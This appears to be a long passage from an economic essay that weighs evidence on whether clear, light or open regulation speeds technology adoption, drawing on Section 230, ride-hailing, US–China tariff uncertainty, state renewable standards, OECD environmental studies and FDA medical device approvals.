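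The evidence that lighter American law led to faster adoption is weaker than the evidence that it helped American companies. Thierer reports that 11 of the world's 15 most valuable internet companies were American and that none were European. This measures where successful companies were based, but Europeans used their products too. Chander cites a survey in which Facebook had 44.3% of the German market in mid-2011, against 9.5% for its largest local rival. Strict law in Europe may have affected who supplied social networks more than whether people used them. However, if every country had been as strict, Facebook might not have existed.

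### Harm and backlash

Section 230 helped websites, but it left some victims without a remedy. Someone using a computer in Berlin posted a false dating profile of the actress Christianne Carafano that included her home address. She sued the company behind the dating site, but Section 230 barred the claim. She could still have sued whoever wrote the profile, if she could have found them. The case is awkward for supporters of permissionless innovation such as Thierer, who rely on courts to deal with harm after it happens. Thierer also wants the law to protect online services from "punishing liability", and here that protection kept the court from considering the harm.

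Chander fears that such costs could turn the public against a technology, changing its reaction from "wow" to "yuck". The phrase comes from Vicki Colvin, a nanotechnology researcher who told Congress in 2003 that genetically modified organisms had followed this path. A backlash could slow adoption because people might stop using the product and legislators might pass stricter rules than they would have chosen at the start.

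When Chander wrote, he saw little movement of users from American social networks to European ones, although Viviane Reding, then the EU's justice commissioner, had argued that strong privacy law would help European companies by winning customers' trust. This example doesn't support the claim that strict rules win enough trust to offset their burdens, though people may be less forgiving of a technology that injures them physically.

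### Light rules that the next government can reverse

Light rules encourage investment only if firms expect them to last. Trump notes in his order that he revoked his predecessor's AI policy in January 2025, and a later president could revoke Trump's just as quickly. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, November 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, noted that members of the new Congress wanted "heavy-handed" AI regulation but faced a presidential veto. A veto protects light rules only while a president who would use it is in office.

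An executive order also has limited power over state laws. Danny Tobey, a lawyer for AI developers and companies trying to adopt AI, said the order meant "even more uncertainty" for them (Kell, 2025, *Businesses face a confusing patchwork of AI policy and rules*).

Strict rules can be just as unstable, though. Colorado passed a demanding AI law and then postponed its effective date, a delay Thierer attributes to the law's costs and confusing provisions. Firms that expect a strict rule to be weakened also have a reason to wait, which Rodrik's examples don't cover.

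A government can make leniency more credible by putting it in a statute, as Congress did with Section 230, and by limiting its own discretion. Londono (2026) complains in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) reports that Thierer objected to the government's intervention against the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, as did Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank. The intervention came six months after Trump promised a "minimally burdensome" policy, so even a firm that believed the government preferred light rules could not have relied on that preference.

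## The case for leaving rules open

The cases for clear rules and for light rules both assume that uncertainty is harmful. The case for leaving rules open is that firms may do more while a rule is undecided, and that a government that decides early may choose a bad rule. Leaving a rule open differs from the permission by default that Thierer defends, because firms don't yet know whether their products will stay legal or what duties will come with them.

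### Small steps that make a larger one possible

In the earlier example of the value of waiting, the firm could only build the whole project or do nothing. Firms can often also take a small step, such as research or a trial in one city, that lets them expand quickly if the rule turns out to be mild. Economists call this a growth option.

Take the same project, which costs 100, with the same even odds and the same discount rate of 10% a year. This time the firm can also run a pilot, which costs 5 today. It also has rivals, so if it does nothing for a year, it enters late and the project is worth 20 less. The firm's average gains are:

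| Value of the project | Build now | Run a pilot, then decide | Do nothing, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 for certain | 10 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 130 or 90 | 10 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| 140 or 80 | 10 | 13.2 | 9.1 |

For example, the pilot in the last row gains 0.5 × (140 − 100) / 1.1 − 5 = 13.2.

The project is worth 110 on average in every row, so only the uncertainty changes. In the middle row the firm builds now, though without rivals it would have waited. In the last row it runs the pilot, because the good outcome is better and the firm can walk away from the bad one. The added uncertainty leads to a pilot but cuts the firm's spending today from 100 to 5. Uncertainty can therefore increase research and trials while holding back large-scale use.

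The pilot beats doing nothing only if the head start is worth more than 11 under the mild rule, so a firm with weak rivals would wait. The argument also applies only when a firm can take a cheap first step. A power company, for example, can't build a twentieth of a nuclear reactor and then wait to see how the rules turn out.

### Green patents and unsettled climate rules

*Waiting or Acting*, a paper by Wang in Management Science, uses data from 2000 to 2020 to test whether polluting American firms wait when environmental rules are unsettled. Wang measured uncertainty with an index of how often eight American newspapers ran articles that combined words about uncertainty, the environment and government policy. When the index was one standard deviation higher, firms filed about 4% more green patents after one year and 7% more after two.

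Public alarm about the climate could raise both the newspaper index and the number of patents. Wang therefore used an instrument, something that changes uncertainty but should not affect patents in any other way. The instrument was the change, two years earlier, in how polarised the US House of Representatives was in its votes on environmental bills. The number of green patents rose with the part of the uncertainty index that this change predicted. Citations to them rose in the simpler comparison but not in this one, so firms may have produced more green inventions without producing more important ones.

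The instrument has weaknesses. Firms may take votes in Congress as a sign that a stricter law is coming, which would affect patents directly. Wang's appendix also defines polarisation as the average gap between the percentages voting yes and no, so a lopsided vote counts as more polarised than a close one. Because the newspaper index is national, the thousands of firm observations contain only about twenty yearly readings of uncertainty.

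Wang's second test uses the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) August 2018 proposal of the Affordable Clean Energy rule, which was to replace a 2015 plan for power plants that the Supreme Court had put on hold. The proposal set no numerical limit and left the states to write standards for each generating unit. The Southern Company, which had a stake in 40 affected units, told investors that the ultimate impact was unknown. Wang used difference-in-differences to compare firms that owned affected plants with other firms that report greenhouse gas emissions to the EPA, before (2014–2017) and after (2019–2020) the proposal. The proposal seems to have raised uncertainty, because the affected firms wrote about it much more in their annual reports from 2018 and the others did not. Wang interprets the results as support for growth options.

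However, the proposal also changed how strict firms could expect the final rule to be, since it based the standards on how efficiently each unit burned fuel. The same problem affects the newspaper index. In an earlier paper, *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firm Pollutant Emissions* (2022), Wang found that heavy polluters were more likely to receive EPA penalties and had higher compliance costs when the index was high. Wang argued that the expected cost of regulation outweighed the value of waiting. If so, firms may have acted because they expected tougher treatment rather than because they were uncertain. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the index's creator, acknowledges that changes in uncertainty are often intertwined with changes in expected strictness.

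Patents measure invention, not adoption, and Wang's evidence on adoption is much weaker. Firms report to the EPA what they have done to reduce pollution at its source. In years of high uncertainty, they were somewhat more likely to have changed their raw materials and somewhat less likely to have changed their operating practices, but both results were only weakly significant. Uncertainty had no clear effect on changes to equipment and production processes. This roughly matches the pattern in the table above, with more research but no clear rise in changes that are hard to undo.

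The effect reverses when the uncertainty is about a reward. *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment* (Wang, Wurgler and Zhang, 2023) examines Chinese cities where subsidies for green investment rose and fell with air pollution, which depends partly on the weather. Where the weather made subsidies less predictable, firms did less green research, applied for fewer patents and employed fewer research staff. The two findings are compatible because a firm that fears a burden can protect itself by inventing a cleaner process, but research can't protect it from losing the subsidy meant to fund that research.

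### Why German power companies invested anyway

*Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009), a case study covering 80% of the German power generation industry, found that companies did not necessarily postpone investments when they were unsure about the future of the EU's emissions trading scheme. The scheme requires them to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Generating plants are expensive and hard to resell, which would normally make companies reluctant to invest under uncertainty.

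According to Hoffmann and colleagues, companies invested to secure resources that would help them compete, to make better use of resources they already had, and to relieve pressure from institutions around them. The first motive fits the head start in the example. A company that invests to relieve pressure, though, may do so even when waiting would be more profitable. The study shows that uncertainty doesn't always stop investment, but it can't show whether companies would have invested more under settled rules, because they all faced the same unsettled scheme.

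Companies that move early are also exposed if politicians reopen the question. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, cast doubt on the EU's emissions trading scheme, which moved the price of carbon permits and the shares of Salzgitter, a steelmaker, and Heidelberg Materials, a cement company. The Wuppertal Institute's *EU ETS The Price of Uncertainty* argues that such doubts erode the business case of companies that invested early, expecting the scheme to last. A growth option is less attractive if the rule could be reopened after the firm has expanded.

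### Getting users before regulators decide

An open rule gives a new company time to win customers, and regulators may then find it hard to take the product away. A survey from early 2017, when few countries had implemented rules for cryptocurrency, gives some evidence that start-ups act on this. The researchers asked fintech ventures, young companies that use technology to provide financial services, to rate their progress in adopting blockchain, the shared digital ledger on which cryptocurrencies run, from 1 (not considering it) to 5 (already adopted). The researchers also asked how concerned the companies were about future taxes, restrictions and bans.

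Among the 108 ventures in the final analysis, those more concerned about future rules were further along in adoption. Ventures with one standard deviation more concern were about a quarter of a stage further along, after controlling for factors such as support from managers and pressure from trading partners. The researchers suggest that new technology firms try to secure a position before regulation makes that harder. Unlike a patent count, the survey measures adoption.

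But adoption probably causes some of the worry about regulation, since a company that has built its business on cryptocurrency has far more reason to fear a ban than one that has never considered it. The questions also covered only unwelcome rules, so they measured fear of strict rules as much as uncertainty. The sample may be unusual too, because only 64 of the 40,000 companies contacted from a commercial database gave complete answers, and the rest of the sample came from start-up directories and online communities.

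Ride-hailing is a clearer example of entry in a legal grey zone. When Lyft, Sidecar and Uber's cheaper service began offering rides in drivers' own cars in San Francisco in 2012, it was unclear whether the law allowed this. Regulators argued about it and eventually wrote new rules that made the services legal. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018) describes a similar pattern across the United States, in which Uber successfully disregarded the taxi rules and politicians later created a separate regime for it while keeping the existing taxi rules.

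*Uber Über regulation?* (Tzur, 2019) found that regulators approved ride-hailing companies in 31 of the 40 largest American cities (77.5%). Existing interest groups somewhat limited this acceptance, but regulators generally seemed to prefer the newcomers to the established taxi trade. A company that expects those odds in each city gains on average by launching before regulators decide, unless a refusal costs it more than 3.4 times what it gains from an approval (0.775 / 0.225). A company whose drivers supply the cars should be able to leave a city fairly cheaply.

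These figures don't show that early launches caused the approvals. Showing that would require a comparison with similar cities where the companies had asked permission first. Regulators might have approved the services anyway because the services were better than taxis. If so, the grey zone brought adoption forward but didn't change the final rule.

The strategy was less successful elsewhere. Pelzer, Frenken and Boon studied UberPop, a service that Uber launched in the Netherlands. Uber had support among users but could not get Dutch taxi law changed to legalise the service. Some countries adjusted their rules to fit the company, and others banned it. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, compares the United States, Germany and Sweden and describes three very different responses.

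Severe penalties also change the calculation. The Mercatus Center's *Innovating Ancient Ride-Hail Regulation* reports that two Uber executives were due to stand trial in Paris, accused of organising illegal taxi services. If a refusal could lead to a criminal conviction, the loss from it may well be more than 3.4 times the gain from an approval. The customer's legal risk matters too. Someone who rides in an unlicensed car has little to lose legally, but a hospital that uses a device of doubtful legality could face a lawsuit from every patient, so an entrant would find it much harder to win hospital customers.

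### What regulators learn by waiting

Regulators who wait can see how people use a technology before they write detailed requirements for it. Lawyers discuss this as a choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says the government decides what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. Montana's 75-mile-an-hour speed limit was a rule, and its requirement that speeds be "reasonable and proper" was a standard. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate matter, so a rule can be simple and a standard can become complicated as decisions build up.

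In Kaplow's analysis, the choice between a rule and a standard depends on who has to work out the right behaviour, and how often. The government does this work once when it writes a rule, whereas every firm has to do it under a standard. Suppose it would cost an agency $200,000 to work out how many of their software's X-ray readings the clinics should recheck, and each clinic $5,000 to predict what an inspector will accept. If only ten clinics use the software, a standard costs $50,000 in total, which is $150,000 less than a rule. A rule is cheaper once more than 40 clinics use the software.

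This supports leaving the requirement open while a technology is rare and writing a precise rule once it spreads. Waiting makes more sense if the software is changing quickly, because the agency might have to repeat its $200,000 study. But the calculation treats the number of clinics as fixed. If vagueness keeps clinics from buying the software, the technology may stay rare, and the precise rule could be delayed for a long time.

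By waiting, a regulator can also learn how much compliance costs, which firms usually know better. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that announces a general duty of care, watches what firms do, and then sets the requirement. Suppose extra rechecks are worth $20,000 a year to a clinic's patients and are equally likely to cost the clinic $10,000 or $40,000. An agency that must decide now would not require them, because the average cost is $25,000. If it could wait and learn the cost, it would require them only when they cost $10,000. Waiting is therefore worth $5,000 per clinic on average, minus whatever is lost when clinics guess the requirement wrong and have to change their procedures.

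Kotowski and colleagues conclude that standards work better when such adjustments are cheap and the regulator is very unsure about firms' costs. They also find that a large firm can exploit the regulator's wish to learn. Suppose one chain owns all the clinics, and rechecks cost $10,000 per clinic if included from the start but $22,000 if added later. If the later cost exceeds the benefit to patients, an agency that weighs costs against benefits will not require the chain to add them, so the chain has a reason to leave them out at the start. The problem largely disappears with many small, independent clinics, because none of them can influence the final requirement alone.

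A city dealing with a ride-hailing company that already has thousands of drivers is in much the same position as that agency. It can learn from the company's record but has less freedom to act on what it learns. Lobbying adds to the company's influence. *Environmental Lobbying, Innovation, and the Green Transition* (Kwon, Lowry and Verardo, 2026) describes firms that respond to unsettled green rules both by innovating and by lobbying to shape them.

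Early use can also lead to a stricter rule. *Green Technology Development and Adoption* (Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf, 2021) models a government that is more likely to tighten a pollution standard when more firms have voluntarily adopted the cleaner technology. A firm that expects its rivals to adopt then has a reason to adopt as well, before the stricter standard arrives.

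## Trade and energy studies that separate the two effects

To test whether certainty has an effect of its own, researchers need a rule that stays the same while expectations about its future change. Such cases are rare with new technologies, because governments are usually still writing the rules, but they sometimes occur in trade and energy policy. Tariffs are especially convenient to study because their strictness is a single public number.

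### The end of the annual vote on China's tariffs

Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, studied what happened to Chinese exports when the United States removed the threat of higher tariffs while hardly changing the tariffs themselves. From 1980 the United States charged Chinese goods the same low rates as goods from most other countries, but only temporarily. In the 1990s, after the Tiananmen Square protests, Congress voted every year on whether to end this arrangement. The House of Representatives voted to end it three times, though China never lost the low rates. In 2000 those rates averaged 4%, and without the arrangement the average would have been 31%. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, and the United States made the low rates permanent the next month.

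American importers had wanted this for years. In 1996 the chief executive of Tyco Toys told a Senate committee that attaching conditions to the renewal would be almost the same as refusing it, because "conditionality means uncertainty."

The threat was much larger for some products than for others, and Handley and Limão built their test on this. For each industry they calculated what share of its export profits the higher tariff would have destroyed. They assumed that profit falls with the cube of one plus the tariff, so at the average rates the loss is

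1 − (1.04 / 1.31)³ = 50%.

The average loss would have been 30% in the third of industries that faced the smallest threat and 64% in the rest. The study compared export growth between 2000 and 2005 across 3,211 industries, using a form of difference-in-differences in which the policy affected every industry and only the size of the threat varied. A typical industry in the low-threat group exported 3.2 times as much to the United States in 2005 as in 2000, and a typical industry in the other group exported 3.9 times as much. The link between threat and growth remained after the study controlled for transport costs and the small changes in tariffs.

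If China's economic reforms had caused the growth, the same industries' exports to Europe and Japan should also have grown faster, but they did not. American imports of these products from other countries showed no such pattern, so American demand does not explain the result either. Taiwan is a particularly good comparison because it joined the WTO within weeks of China but had never faced an annual vote. The growth of its exports had no significant relation to the size of the threat to China.

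The effect appeared only in industries where starting to export costs a lot and firms can't recover the money. Handley and Limão identified these industries by how strongly exporting a product in one year predicted exporting it in the next. The theory of the value of waiting implies that the effect should be limited to these industries, and a different cause of the growth would be unlikely to produce the same pattern.

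Small changes in political support for the low rates seem to have made little difference. Between 1996 and 2001, the share of the House voting to end them varied between about 33% and 40%, and the gap in exports between industries facing large and small threatened rate increases stayed much the same. The gap narrowed only once the low rates became permanent.

Extra exports also lower prices, which makes the market less attractive to the next exporter. After allowing for this, Handley and Limão estimate that ending the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by 32 log points (about 38%), more than a third of their growth between 2000 and 2005. With the threat still in place, Chinese goods would have made up 3.3% of American spending on manufactures in 2005 instead of 4.5%.

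In the same model, the entry of Chinese exporters rises by 61 log points, or 84%. The trade records list products rather than firms, so they don't show the entry of exporters directly, but more new products appeared in the industries that had faced a larger threat.

The evidence on technology upgrading is indirect, because Handley and Limão had no data on what exporters spent on it. The average price of existing products fell most where the threat had been largest. If the end of the threat had only drawn in new exporters, who would have been less efficient than the established ones, the average price should have risen. Exporters' investment in better technology would explain the fall, though other explanations are possible.

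### Lower risk or a lower expected tariff

The tariff in force stayed at about 4%, but the tariff exporters could expect fell. Removing the threat of a higher tariff made the policy more lenient as well as more certain, so the rise of 32 log points doesn't yet show that certainty matters by itself.

Handley and Limão separate the two by working out what exporters expected. The export figures imply that Chinese firms acted as if there were a 13% chance each year of the high tariffs. In the central version of the model, there was a 28% chance that the temporary arrangement would eventually give way to the high tariffs and a 72% chance that it would give way to permanent low ones. At the average rates, the expected long-run tariff was therefore about

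0.28 × 31% + 0.72 × 4% = 12%.

Suppose the tariff in each industry had already stood at the level exporters expected in the long run, and the United States had promised to keep it there. The promise would have removed the risk without lowering the expected tariff. Handley and Limão calculate that exports would have risen by 23 log points, or 71% of the total effect. The other 9 log points came from fixing the tariff well below the expected level.

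This is good evidence that certainty has an effect of its own, but the figure of 71% depends heavily on an assumption about how long American firms expected an agreement to last. Handley and Limão needed that assumption to arrive at the 28%, and their other estimates are compatible with anything from 13% to 100%. The value chosen makes little difference to the total effect but greatly changes how it is split between certainty and leniency. At 100%, the expected tariff would be 31%, so a promise to keep it there would remove no threat, and the whole effect would come from leniency.

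Even the 23 log points come from ruling out a bad outcome. In line with the bad news principle, exporters in the model respond only to the possibility that tariffs will rise. A promised cap of 12% would have done almost as much for exports as a tariff fixed at 12%. WTO commitments are caps of this kind, and members remain free to charge less.

Handley and Limão also calculate that the threat held back exports as much as a permanent tariff increase of about 5 percentage points. A settled tariff of about 9% would therefore have produced the same exports as a 4% tariff under threat of an increase. If the United States had settled the tariff at 7%, exports would have grown despite the stricter rule, but at 12% they would have fallen. So a government can make a rule stricter and still increase exports by making it certain, but in this case only up to a little more than double the existing tariff.

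The size of the permanent tariff increase that would have the same effect as the tariff threat depends on the outcome measured. For the prices that American consumers paid, the threat was as bad as a permanent increase of 13 percentage points. A settled tariff encourages American manufacturers to replace the missing imports, but an unsettled one also makes them wary because it might come down.

That worry leads to the paper's clearest case for certainty alone, although it is a simulation. Handley and Limão model the United States abandoning all its trade agreements and leaving future tariffs uncertain, as it once did for China. If the tariff starts at its long-run average of 21%, the added risk reduces entry by both foreign and American firms. Foreign firms fear a higher tariff and American firms fear a lower one, so a promise of leniency could not reassure both, but a settled tariff could.

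Threats can also raise trade for a while, because buyers can stockpile many goods. VoxChina's *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* recalls stories of Londoners eating their stockpiled Nutella after Britain postponed its exit from the EU. A study of only the months before a deadline might therefore suggest that uncertainty increases trade. Handley and Limão's comparison of 2000 with 2005 should be less prone to this problem.

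### Renewable power in states that had repealed a law

Many American states have a renewable portfolio standard, which requires electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. The standard is a burden on suppliers, but it gives companies that build wind farms reason to expect customers. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, examined whether companies built less in states where they had reason to doubt that the standard would provide those customers.

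Fabrizio judged a state's reliability by its record on a separate reform. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure and deregulate their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. The figures below show new renewable capacity in megawatts a year and cover only states that adopted a renewable standard. They come from slides titled *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, which Fabrizio (2011) presented before the article appeared.

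| | Before the standard | After the standard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that had repealed restructuring | 45 | 108 | 63 |
| Other states | 28 | 204 | 176 |

The states with a past repeal gained 112 megawatts a year less than the others. After Fabrizio controlled for electricity prices, local politics, existing capacity and other differences, the standards still had a clear effect in the other states, but no statistically significant effect in the states with a repeal.

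Fabrizio found no sign that the standards themselves differed between the two groups, so strictness was roughly constant while stability varied. In most states, companies built more when the state still needed more renewable power to meet its own standard, but in the eight states with a repeal this response almost disappeared. Companies there responded no less strongly to shortfalls elsewhere in the region, which makes it less likely that these states were simply bad places to build. Companies seem to have distrusted these states' standards in particular.

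Eight states is a small sample, however, with only 26 yearly observations after a standard took effect. Repealing restructuring may also have made it harder for independent companies to sell power, whether or not they trusted the state. Fabrizio tried to address this by predicting repeals from features of state government, such as whether voters elect the utility commissioners, and got similar results, but those features could also affect investment in other ways.

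The two cases complement each other because Chinese exporters feared a stricter rule, while wind developers feared that the state would excuse electricity suppliers from their obligations. Instability reduced investment in both cases, which is hard to explain if leniency is all that matters. Fabrizio's outcome is also closer to adoption than exports or patents are, since new wind farms put a technology to use.

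Neither finding shows that investors care about stability for its own sake. A one-in-three chance of repeal makes a wind farm's payoff both lower on average and less predictable. Handley and Limão separate these two effects, but Fabrizio's data don't allow that. Evidence from oil and gas has the same limitation. *The Economic Impact of Uncertainty About US Regulations of the Energy Sector* (2025) uses an index based on more than 600,000 newspaper articles and finds that drilling and production fall when uncertainty about the industry's rules rises, but this may be because drillers expect tougher rules at such times.

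### Strictness, predictability and flexibility

Nick Johnstone, Ivan Haščič and Margarita Kalamova, then economists at the OECD, compared countries' environmental policies in their working paper *Environmental Policy Design Characteristics and Technological Innovation* (2010). They used patents to examine which features of policy encourage inventions for reducing pollution, managing waste and limiting climate change. Johnstone and Haščič's *Environmental Policy Design for Technological Innovation and Economic Growth* (2012) defines the three that matter here. Stringency is how ambitious a policy is compared with business as usual, predictability is how certain and credible its signal is, and flexibility is how much room it leaves firms to find new technologies and methods.

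Flexibility differs from both leniency and vagueness. A law that orders a power plant to install a particular filter is clear and rigid. A charge on each kilogram of nitrogen oxides, like the one Sweden introduced in the 1990s, is just as clear and can be just as strict on pollution, but it lets the plant choose the cheapest way to cut its emissions. Compliance therefore usually costs firms less, so a flexible rule is somewhat more lenient when leniency is measured by compliance cost.

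Haščič, Johnstone and Kalamova (2009), in *Environmental Policy Flexibility, Search and Innovation*, compared 73 countries over 2001–2003 and found that flexibility raised the number of environmental patents over and above the effect of strictness. In another study, Johnstone and Haščič found that, at a given level of strictness, countries with more flexible policies were more likely to produce inventions that other countries took up and to benefit from foreign ones. A method invented to meet one country's detailed requirements may be of little use elsewhere.

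The OECD work is less informative about certainty. Its clearest comparison concerns public research budgets. Johnstone and Haščič report that patents rose with a 1% increase in the amount of money and fell with a 1% increase in its volatility. But a research budget is a subsidy, and a company that loses a grant is in a different position from one that faces a new duty, so the comparison can't establish whether the strictness of a rule or its predictability has the larger effect on patents.

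Johnstone and Haščič's estimates show that the relative effects of fuel prices and public research spending can vary greatly between technologies. To get 1% more patents for hybrid cars, a government could raise fuel prices by 5% or public research spending by 53%. For electric cars, which were further from the market at the time, it would have had to raise fuel prices by 63% or research spending by 14%. The same rise in fuel prices therefore increased patenting far more for hybrids, which were nearly ready to sell.

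### Strong climate policy as protection against uncertainty

*Global uncertainty reduces innovation in renewable energy*, by Bettarelli, Pizzuto and Furceri, covers 81 countries from 1976 to 2020. A rise in uncertainty about as large as the one Brexit caused reduced renewable energy patents by about 1.5% after two years, roughly one percentage point more than it reduced other patents. The reduction was considerably smaller in countries with stronger climate policy and larger where policy was weak. This is the opposite of what we would expect if strictness and uncertainty were both simply burdens, because firms under strict rules should then suffer at least as much from uncertainty as other firms.

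A plausible reason is that climate policy guarantees some demand. If the law taxes coal or requires suppliers to buy wind power, an inventor of better turbines has less reason to worry about a recession. But the policies also include research subsidies and guaranteed prices, so "strong" policy burdens polluters and often benefits the inventors whose patents Bettarelli and colleagues counted.

Their index also measures general political and economic uncertainty, which may be why the result differs so much from that of *Waiting or Acting*, where American polluters filed more green patents when environmental rules were unsettled. A cleaner process may protect a company from a new pollution rule but not from a financial crisis. Under high financial stress, renewable patents had fallen by about 7% after four years.

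Reviews of the wider literature broadly agree that demanding environmental rules can help. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report moderate positive effects on green innovation. Meyers and de Streel add that firms must have a realistic alternative to switch to, because otherwise a strict rule only raises the cost of what they already do. They also think that rules can be too weak, because a weak rule may impose paperwork without changing anyone's behaviour. They think it is best to combine an ambitious goal with freedom over how to reach it, which is close to the OECD result. Amazon and Microsoft helped support their project, and companies like these have an interest in freedom over methods, though the OECD's evidence is independent of them.

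### Overlapping national and regional rules

Firms can be unsure how rules from two governments fit together, even when each rule is clear. Spain is a test case because its regions have wide powers. In *The Impact of "Green Regulation" on Firms' Innovation*, a Banque de France working paper, Mora-Sanguinetti, Peñasco and Spruk (2025) counted national and regional environmental rules from 2008 to 2022 and compared the counts with measures of innovation by firms. Having more national rules was associated with more innovation, while regional rules had mixed or negligible effects. When both levels of government were active, innovation still rose, but by less than with national rules alone.

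Mora-Sanguinetti and colleagues see this as evidence that fragmented rules reduce the benefits of regulation. The finding partly fits American companies' complaint about fifty sets of state AI laws, but in Spain, overlap weakened a positive effect and did not make firms innovate less than they would have with no green rules.

The paper counts rules and doesn't measure how strict they are. Ten minor amendments therefore count for more than one sweeping law, and a high count could mean that the rules keep changing. The count also doesn't show whether regional rules contradict national ones or fill in their details. Overlapping rules also add compliance costs, however clear they are. Regional rules may have had little effect because a single region is too small a market to justify a new invention.

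Meyers and de Streel describe a case where a single rule seems to have helped. Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in mobile network equipment after the EU required a common standard, GSM, while the United States let several standards compete. The two companies had helped to develop GSM, so they had a head start as well as a large, predictable market. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah note that most studies look at one type of regulation at a time, so there is little other evidence on how overlapping rules combine.

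### Limits for new technologies

Chinese toys and American wind farms were established products. Exporters knew what they could sell and were unsure only about what the government would do. With a new technology, firms are also unsure whether the product works and whether anyone wants it. Settling the rules leaves those doubts in place, so it may speed adoption less than the trade results suggest.

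Exporters also knew exactly what the worst case was, because American law listed the higher tariff for every product. A company with a new technology may not know its worst case, which could be an outright ban or a requirement nobody has thought of yet. A credible promise to rule out such outcomes could be worth more than the trade figures imply, but it is harder to make while officials are still learning about the risks.

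Handley and Limão found no effect where entry costs were low, so their result applies more to companies that build data centres or run long clinical trials than to businesses that try new software.

Unlike a tariff, a safety rule may also reassure buyers. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah cite research in which moderate liability for defective products encouraged innovation by making consumers more confident, while very strict liability could deter radical inventions. They also report that flexible legal systems tend to favour radical innovation, while rigid, predictable ones tend to favour small improvements to existing products. That finding comes from comparing countries, which differ in many other ways, but it is a reason to doubt that stability helps new technologies as much as established ones. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah found the least research on emerging sectors.

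The main limitation of the trade and renewable energy cases is that they test the effect of stable rules but not of clear ones. The rules were already clear, since an exporter could look up both the 4% and the 31% tariff, and a wind developer could read the standard. The maker of a new medical device, by contrast, may not know which tests the regulator will ask for.

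## Clearer guidance and lighter approval for medical devices and biotechnology

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has changed how clear its rules are and how strict they are more or less separately. It published guidance on how it would judge applications for some types of device, and it moved other types into a category with lighter requirements.

### How the FDA approves devices

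Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, after a series of well-publicised failures. The agency sorts device types into three classes by risk.

| Class | Examples | What the maker must usually do | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressors, stethoscopes | Register its facility | A small fee |
| II (moderate risk) | Hearing aids | Show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | $24 million |
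| III (high risk) | Pacemakers, artificial heart valves | Show that the device is safe and effective, with clinical evidence | $75 million |

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) takes the two large figures for the cost of each route from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies. Young companies have a reason to complain about regulation, so the figures may be too high, but the gap between the classes is clearly large.

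The requirements are also hardest to predict for Class III devices. A new drug normally goes through three phases of randomised trials, and the contents of a drug application are well defined. Devices vary too much for a single standard like this. A pacemaker and a breast implant, for example, are implanted differently and can fail in different ways, so the law accepts several kinds of study, as long as qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude from them that the device is safe and effective. A company can therefore finish its trials and then learn that it ran the wrong ones. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, thought in 2002 that it was close to approval. The FDA recommended a much larger trial instead, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

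### Why the first device of its kind waits longer

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 approvals of Class III devices with applications filed between 1977 and 2007. The FDA gives each narrow type of device a product code, and Stern compared the first device in each code with those that followed. The first spent 34% longer in the approval process than the second, a difference of 7.2 months. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), puts the cost of such a delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen rely on this delay in their argument for regulatory certainty.

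Drugs show the opposite pattern. Among 693 drugs that the FDA approved, approval took about 2% longer with each later place in the queue for a given disease group. This makes sense if the FDA most wants to approve the first treatment of its kind, since patients have no alternative. Stern argues that the FDA has the same preference for devices, but that its uncertainty about how to evaluate the first device of a kind outweighs that preference.

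That doubt could have two sources. Reviewers may not understand an unfamiliar technology, or they may understand it but have no agreed way to judge the application. Only the second is a lack of regulatory clarity, so a government can't remove the first by explaining its rules better.

Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, show how Stern separated the two. The FDA approved the first one in 1984, when it still had to learn how such a device interacts with the heart. From 1997 it put some newer defibrillators under new product codes because their design had changed, for example to use two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The first device under each of these codes was formally new, but the FDA had been reviewing defibrillators for more than a decade. If unfamiliar technology caused the delay, the FDA should have approved these devices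 quickly.

Once Stern accounted for whether a heart device was in a new product code, whether its technology was new did not help explain the approval time. But the FDA doesn't assign product codes at random. A second electrode may raise safety questions, and a design change large enough to need a new code may deserve a longer review. The test makes it unlikely that unfamiliar technology was the main cause of the delay, but it is weaker evidence that unclear requirements caused all of it.

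### What published guidance did to approval times

Cases in which the FDA wrote down its criteria provide more direct evidence. Drug-eluting stents are small tubes that hold an artery open and release medication. Companies first applied for approval of these stents in 2002, but the FDA didn't publish formal guidance on how it would evaluate them until 2008. By then, five companies had applied and the agency had approved four. Stern examined this document and eight others like it, each for a type of device that already had several approvals. Approval times were about 40%, or 6.1 months, shorter for companies that applied after the guidance was published.

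This is close to the case in which a regulator explains a duty without changing it, because the device types stayed in Class III and makers still had to show safety and effectiveness. But delay is part of what makes a rule strict, so guidance that saves six months also makes the rule less strict.

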